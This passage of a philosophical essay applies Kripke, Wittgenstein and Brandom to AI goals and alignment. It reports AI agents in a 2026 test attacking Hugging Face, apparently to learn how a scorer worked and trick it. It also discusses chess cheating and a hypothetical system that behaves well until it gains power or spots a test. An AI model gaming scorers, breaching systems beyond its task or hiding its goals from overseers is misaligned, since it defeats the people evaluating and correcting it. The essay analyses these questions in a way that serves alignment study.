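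Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions *propositional attitudes*. Chalmers wants researchers to work out a system's propositional attitudes from its mechanisms and behaviour, which he calls *propositional interpretability*. The long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of the system's most relevant attitudes. He thinks researchers can do this without deciding whether AI systems have minds. In a broad sense, even a thermostat that registers 60 degrees and is set to 70 has a representation and a goal.

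Chalmers compares the project with *radical interpretation*, which Donald Davidson described in 1973. Davidson's interpreter starts with only a person's behaviour. In David Lewis's version, from a year later, the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Engineers with a copy of a network are nearly in the position of Lewis's interpreter.

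Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside a network will be enough. Researchers often use a *probe*, a small separate program that learns to classify a network's internal activity. Suppose a probe learns to distinguish the activity for true sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", from the activity for false ones. It may have found where the network represents truth, or where it represents what experts widely believe. Almost all the training sentences would get the same label either way, just as the guard's beatings fitted both Oak and Green. One early probe worked on affirmative sentences but failed on sentences containing a negation.

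Even if the probe did find something that tracks truth, the system might only *accept* the sentences, meaning that it acts on them for the purpose at hand. A barrister can accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. She may act the same way in court whether she accepts his innocence or believes it, so an observer would also have to see what she does elsewhere, such as whether she would lend him her savings. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to watch a system in many settings, with different stakes, before they can say which attitude an internal state is.

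They take an example from research on weakly electric fish, which locate objects by sensing distortions in an electric field. Biologists had studied how the fish responded to signals that covered the whole body. The biologists realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after they watched the fish hunt. When they tested narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

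The simple tidying robot shows why behaviour matters even when the weights are few and easy to read. An engineer can tell from its two weights that it prefers the door only if she knows which input responds to the door and which to the box. Both inputs come on together in the training rooms, so she would have to move the box and see which input responds to it.

Friedman and Duede want researchers to start with behaviour, but their argument supports combining behavioural and internal evidence more clearly than it supports putting behaviour first. Feucht and colleagues changed an internal state and watched what happened to the answer, which told them more than either kind of evidence could have alone. Behavioural evidence also leaves rival explanations to rule out, as the example of the father who loses at chess shows.

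### Two motives for one attack

Researchers who attribute motives to AI systems can easily find what they expect. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares these researchers with the scientists who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded his chimpanzee's exchanges with its trainers and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted its signs. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar risk in a study of AI systems that cheat at chess. The study counted unexpected moves as cheating because the system might have meant them to confuse its opponent, but they might equally have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a claim about motives needs a rival explanation, a control condition and a theory of what would count as evidence.

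Investigators of a real incident may not have a control condition. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents may have been trying to find solutions to their tasks, or to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Either aim gave them a reason to search the same private data.

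METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) favours the second motive. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. It used other AI agents to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. According to this analysis, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. At least 86 must have had both interests, so these counts hardly separate the two motives. When the analysing agents had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for around 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30 per cent.

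The agents' beliefs may be better evidence than these counts. Many were confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a solution. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got their answers, which gave them a strong reason to find out how the scorer worked. As Chalmers's account would suggest, the agents' conduct is evidence of a goal only when combined with their beliefs.

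METR acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. Its staff had no time to check the classifications in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might seek another's transcript for reasons other than finding a solution. The model that did the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents.

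The case also rests on the agents' written reasoning, and Qwen3-32B's sums show that written steps can have little to do with a model's answer. The reasoning is somewhat easier to trust here, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning and the agents did not seem to disguise theirs. But METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful. Perhaps neither motive describes those agents well.

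A direct test would be to give such an agent a choice between the scorer's code and the solutions. METR couldn't run this test on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

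## Is an AI system's uncertain goal the same problem as Kripke's?

METR's missing test would have given investigators evidence about what the agents at Hugging Face wanted. No such test would help the woman who answers 125, because Kripke's sceptic already lets her cite everything she has done and would do. Still, her position has a lot in common with that of someone training an AI system. Barman and colleagues treat a model's training data as the counterpart of a speaker's past use. Wittgenstein's pupil also belongs in the comparison, since he learned from somebody else.

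| | Wittgenstein's pupil | Kripke's woman | The tidying robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record so far | The series up to 1000 | Sums of numbers up to 56 | 10,000 training sessions |
| Expected rule or goal | Add-two | Plus | Put toys in the box |
| Rival that also fits | Schmadd-two | Quus | Take toys to the door |
| First case that separates them | The step after 1000 | 68 + 57 | A box under the window |
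| Source of correction | The teacher | Her neighbours | The reward function |
| What sets the standard | What the teacher meant | What she herself meant | What the engineers wanted |

The cases differ in the last row. The woman's answer has to match what she herself meant, whereas the robot, like the pupil, has to meet a standard that somebody else brought to the training.

### Arvan's case against alignment

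The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks that puzzles like Kripke's show that *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, can't be reliably achieved. He argued this in a 2024 paper in the journal *AI & Society* and summarised it in January 2025 in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. The paper draws on Kripke, on Goodman's grue and on the underdetermination of scientific theories. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

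1. People can put a language model in endlessly many situations, so it might have learned any of endlessly many functions.
2. Researchers can find out which function it has learned only by observing its outputs and its internal activity, and only in a tiny share of those situations.
3. For every aligned function that fits their observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit equally well.
4. So no evidence can reliably show that the model has learned an aligned function.

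Arvan illustrates step 3 with two functions. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to do so until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every observation before that date fits both. No model gained such power then, so the two functions will always agree, but anyone can write a similar function with a later date.

Step 3 is true of a model's outputs, for the same reason that some formula fits any three points plus any fourth you choose. It is less obviously true once the evidence includes the weights. A pocket calculator with no clock can't add correctly until midnight and incorrectly afterwards, unless it breaks or the laws of physics change. A language model with fixed weights can't do so either, unless its input indicates the time. The rival hypotheses that are consistent with a full description of the machine are therefore claims about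 what it would do with inputs that nobody has tried. There are far too many of these inputs to check, but there is a fact about what the machine would do with each one.

To get from step 3 to step 4, Arvan also needs the premise that evidence which fits two hypotheses equally well can't make it reasonable to believe one of them.

### Would the argument rule out trusting anyone?

Suppose a babysitter has looked after two children every Friday for five years, and their parents have never spent a night abroad. Her conduct fits the goal "look after the children", but it also fits "look after the children until their parents first spend a night abroad, then leave them alone". The parents could invent any number of similar goals that also fit. If Arvan's reasoning is sound, they can't reliably tell that she is trustworthy, however long they have known her. The same reasoning implies that nobody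 can rely on gravity, since every falling object so far has behaved as it would if gravity were going to stop in 2030.

Arvan partly accepts the comparison with people. He writes in Scientific American that we can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI only in the way we get it from one another, through police forces, armies and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But this remedy also depends on predicting how a system will behave. If step 4 is right, nobody can reliably establish that deterrence will work, because a system that has always responded to it may have learned to do so only until some future date.

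A defender could answer that simplicity is a good guide to nature but not to language models, because learning algorithms can have complicated effects that nobody intended. This answer has some merit. Parents also know a great deal about other babysitters and about people in general, whereas no one has comparable experience with a new kind of AI system. But the argument now depends on what training tends to produce, a matter of inductive bias that researchers can study, rather than on the existence of infinitely many rival functions.

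Arvan's paper also concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence there is. This doesn't follow from the number of rivals. Suppose someone thinks it 50 per cent likely that a model will always tell the truth. She divides the other 50 per cent among infinitely many rivals: 25 per cent that it starts lying in the first year, 12.5 per cent that it starts in the second, and so on. If the model tells the truth for two years, the first two rivals are ruled out. The rest had only 12.5 per cent between them, so the truthful function is now 80 per cent likely. After ten years it is 99.9 per cent likely. Her starting figures are arbitrary, but she couldn't have given infinitely many rivals equal shares, because any share above zero would add up to more than 100 per cent.

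However, ten years of truthfulness from a model without power would do little to rule out that it would lie once it had power. Arvan's best point is that language models have never had real power over humanity, so no safety test has shown how they would use it. A system whose goals conflicted with its makers' would also have a reason to behave well until it had power. Such a system is the schemer of the behavioural selection model. Unlike quus, it is a practical concern, and that concern doesn't depend on Kripke's argument.

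Whether training is likely to produce such a system is a separate question. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants that misgeneralized goals may escape detection, and that a system planning to disempower people would be unlikely to reveal its plan. But it points out that many known examples involve very simple agents, such as one that collects keys and neglects the chests they open. Any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. The paper finds no example of misgeneralization close to the degree a catastrophe would require.

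This is a useful check on arguments that treat every conceivable goal as a real danger. But a system that can explain a mistake may still make it, as models do when they describe one way of adding and use another. The attack on Hugging Face, a month after the paper, was much more serious than collecting unnecessary keys, though far from a catastrophe. It may or may not count as goal misgeneralization.

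### What a guarantee would require

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues for a more limited result than Arvan's. The paper considers procedures that inspect a system and declare it aligned or not. Agarwal argues that when alignment requires good behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs, any such procedure will pass some misaligned systems, fail some aligned ones, or not finish in a reasonable time.

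Any two are possible together. For example, a procedure that passes every system is quick and never fails an aligned one. Existing software can also prove, fairly quickly, that a network has some property throughout a limited range of inputs, but it certifies nothing outside that range. The result therefore rules out a complete guarantee but allows partial ones.

Agarwal's main example is a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not. Their outputs differ only for numbers between 0.04 and 0.06, so even a million tests outside that range would not tell them apart.

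One test at 0.05 would tell the two systems apart, since the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. A tester who knows that the system has a threshold and where the acceptable limit lies would know to test there. An engineer who could read the threshold in the code would not need to test at all. Agarwal's general theorem about testing assumes a much harder situation, in which, for any finite set of tests, some aligned system and some misaligned one would give the same answers. This assumption is close to Arvan's step 3. How much it matters depends on how many kinds of system the tester has to take seriously.

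### Missing a goal and having none to miss

Agarwal assumes that every system has a definite alignment score, even if nobody can compute it. Researchers who study goal misgeneralization make a similar assumption when they say that the CoinRun agents went wrong because they were supposed to get the coin. Kripke's sceptic doubts that such facts exist. If nothing made it true that the engineers wanted toys in the box, a robot that heaps the toys beside the door has not missed the engineers' goal, because they had no definite goal.

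So a full-strength version of Kripke's argument would leave nothing for a system to be aligned with, rather than just making alignment harder. Arvan can't accept that version, because step 3 of his argument sorts functions into aligned and misaligned ones. Lying after midnight is misaligned only if it is already settled what telling the truth after midnight would be. His argument is therefore closer to Goodman's than to Kripke's, since Goodman took the meanings of his words for granted. Barman and colleagues also separate Kripke's problem from general doubts about induction, but then ask what justifies the assumption that new inputs will resemble the training data, which sounds very much like one of those doubts.

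New evidence also bears differently on the two problems. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, they learned something about what their agents were pursuing. The sceptic is asking whether the woman's next answer is faithful to her past, so the answer itself can't settle anything for him. An engineer cares less about a robot's faithfulness to its past than about what it will do in the family's playroom, which she can find out by putting it there.

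The two problems are most alike when two goals would lead to the same behaviour however long anyone watched. Potential shaping, for example, gave two equally good descriptions of the goal of the agent in the three rooms. If nothing in the agent's weights corresponded to one description rather than the other, there might be no fact about which was right. This would be roughly Kripke's kind of indeterminacy, but it would be fairly harmless as long as the agent stayed in circumstances where both descriptions predicted the same actions.

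### Do engineers know what they wanted?

Someone who thinks the problems are the same can reply that Kripke's question also applies to the engineers' intention. The engineers trained the robot in rooms where the box was beside the door, and perhaps none of them ever thought about windows. If the sceptic asks what made it true that they wanted toys in the box, wherever it was, they can cite no better fact than the woman could.

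This reply is correct, but it is of no special concern to engineers because it applies equally to a shopping list, a marriage vow and the sentence "No AI system is reliably aligned." Engineers can use any answer philosophers have for the shopping list, and if there is no answer, the difficulty still predates AI.

Intentions also have ordinary gaps, which matter more in practice. José Antonio Pérez-Escobar and Deniz Sarikaya, two philosophers who applied Wittgenstein's later work to AI alignment in 2024, give an example from chess. Players in a tournament have one minute per move, and one player accidentally knocks over some pieces and spends part of her minute putting them back. The rule doesn't settle whether that time counts. The organisers can add a clause about fallen pieces, but a later accident will expose a gap in that clause too.

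The agent that had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line faced a gap of this sort. This kind of indeterminacy requires only that people stop thinking about new cases at some point, as they always do, so it doesn't depend on a sceptical argument.

### Regularity without obligation

If researchers knew exactly what a model would do with every possible input, they could largely answer Brandom's objection that behaviour shows many regularities at once, because there would be no untried cases on which two candidate functions could differ. They would still not have answered his objection that a regularity is not a norm. Even if a robot put every toy in the box in every possible playroom, that regularity would not make it correct for the robot to do so, just as a planet's regular orbit does not make its path correct.

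Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, makes this second complaint about language models. People who correct a child treat her as committed to something, and expect her to defend it or change her mind when somebody objects. Sambrotta grants that training on human ratings involves correction, but thinks this correction only adjusts a model's statistics. Chatbots offer reasons and withdraw claims when users challenge them, but he calls this a simulation of assertion.

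The contrast between norms and statistics is less clear than it looks. A neurologist could describe the child's schooling as adjustments to her brain, but the child would still have committed herself when she said that the shop was shut. Brandom holds that commitments come from how people treat one another. So if enough people held a chatbot to what it had said, Sambrotta would need to explain why it still had no commitments. He could point out that little happens to the chatbot when it breaks a promise, since a customer who was promised a refund will demand the money from the shop.

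Not everyone thinks meaning needs norms. *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* (Janović and Babič, 2026) uses Paul Horwich's theory, on which a word gets its meaning from an idealised law about when people accept sentences that contain it. On this theory, a speaker needs no special inner state of understanding if their use of the word is close enough to the community's. Mistakes are departures from the ideal law caused by interfering factors. But Horwich then has to explain which factors count as interfering, and Smith's failure to carry raised a problem for Warren at the same point.

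An engineer may not care who is right, since a reliable clock is useful without having standards of its own. But the difference could matter in an unfamiliar situation. If the agent that followed the anti-expert had treated visiting the spheres in the right order as its standard, its penalties would have been a sign that it was making a mistake.

### Is human feedback a practice?

If norms exist only within practices of correction, training may be one. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) takes this view of agents that developed a signaling code from scratch while learning a task. Wittgenstein held that a sign has meaning only within a practice that separates correct from incorrect uses, and the paper claims that "task reward supplies this practice".

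Brandom would object that reward separates useful signals from useless ones, rather than correct signals from incorrect ones. Suppose an agent sends a signal when its battery is low, and that in training its battery is low only when it is far from the charger. The rewards fit "my battery is low" and "I am far from the charger" equally well. If the battery later runs low right beside the charger, a reward for the signal would show that sending it helped. It would not show that the signal was correct, because a correct report can be useless and a false one can be helpful.

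Human raters add more to training than a task reward does, because they already have standards. Janović and Babič describe Sellars's view that children learn to speak from experienced speakers, who know how people ought to talk and encourage learners to talk that way. Raters who teach a chatbot to be polite are in much the same position, and in a better one than the guard at the hut, whose community had no norms to begin with.

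This explains where the standard comes from, but not whether the model ever shares it. Children who learn this way go on to correct other people, including their parents. Models do some correcting too. Li and colleagues, for example, had one model score how harmful another's answers were. But such a score is useful to researchers only as far as it agrees with people's judgement, so the model's verdict isn't final in the way an adult speaker's sometimes is.

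Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya think that people mostly apply rules the same way because they share a psychology, social groups and a culture. They therefore propose that trainers tell a model only whether it carried out a command satisfactorily, because an explanation would just give it more words to interpret. They also propose that the model learn what sorts of people gave which verdicts.

Leaving out explanations avoids the regress of signs at the hostel, but it brings back the problem from the hut. A model learns no more about what it did wrong from a bare "unsatisfactory" than the villagers learned from a beating. In the experiments with inoculation prompting, a short instruction changed what models learned from the same answers, which suggests that words can help. Their proposal that models learn from people carrying out commands in many different settings seems more promising. A robot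 that had watched families tidy up with the box in a different place each time would have much less reason to prefer the door.

They admit that none of this settles what a rule requires in a situation nobody foresaw. In their view, people then improvise and argue until they agree, whereas machines only process symbols mechanically. That contrast is less convincing now that anyone can ask a chatbot about the fallen chess pieces, and it will weigh the considerations and suggest a ruling. But only the arbiter has the authority to bind the players, even if the chatbot's ruling is wiser.

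Barman and colleagues find another difference in how people and models are judged on new cases. A speaker belongs to a continuing practice, whereas a model under test is judged only against a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". If the answer key doesn't cover ferns, the benchmark can't show whether a fern is acceptable. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses the point. They add that even a continuing practice determines only which answers count as correct, not what ability produces them.

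Correction that continues after release is more like a practice. If the family complains about the heap beside the door, the company can train the next version with boxes under windows. The company is then responding to what the robot did, as the teacher does when the pupil writes 1004, rather than to an item on an old list.

Ratings are nevertheless one-sided, unlike Brandom's scorekeeping. When a tired rater marks down a good answer, training makes the model less likely to give such answers, unless somebody else catches the mistake. The rater is then as infallible as the guard who beat the woman with a leaf in her hair. In conversation, a chatbot can object when a user tells it that it has made an error, and sometimes the user checks and gives way. Each has then treated the other as open to correction, although the chatbot will often have no record of it the next day.

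A practice can hold someone to a rule only while other people can respond. This is why Arvan's example of gaining power is harder to deal with than a fern or a badly placed toy box. A system that behaved well only while people could correct it would agree with every correction it received, and people could not correct its first serious departure. Engineers can simulate that situation in advance, but a system that recognises the simulation has no reason to treat it differently from any other test.
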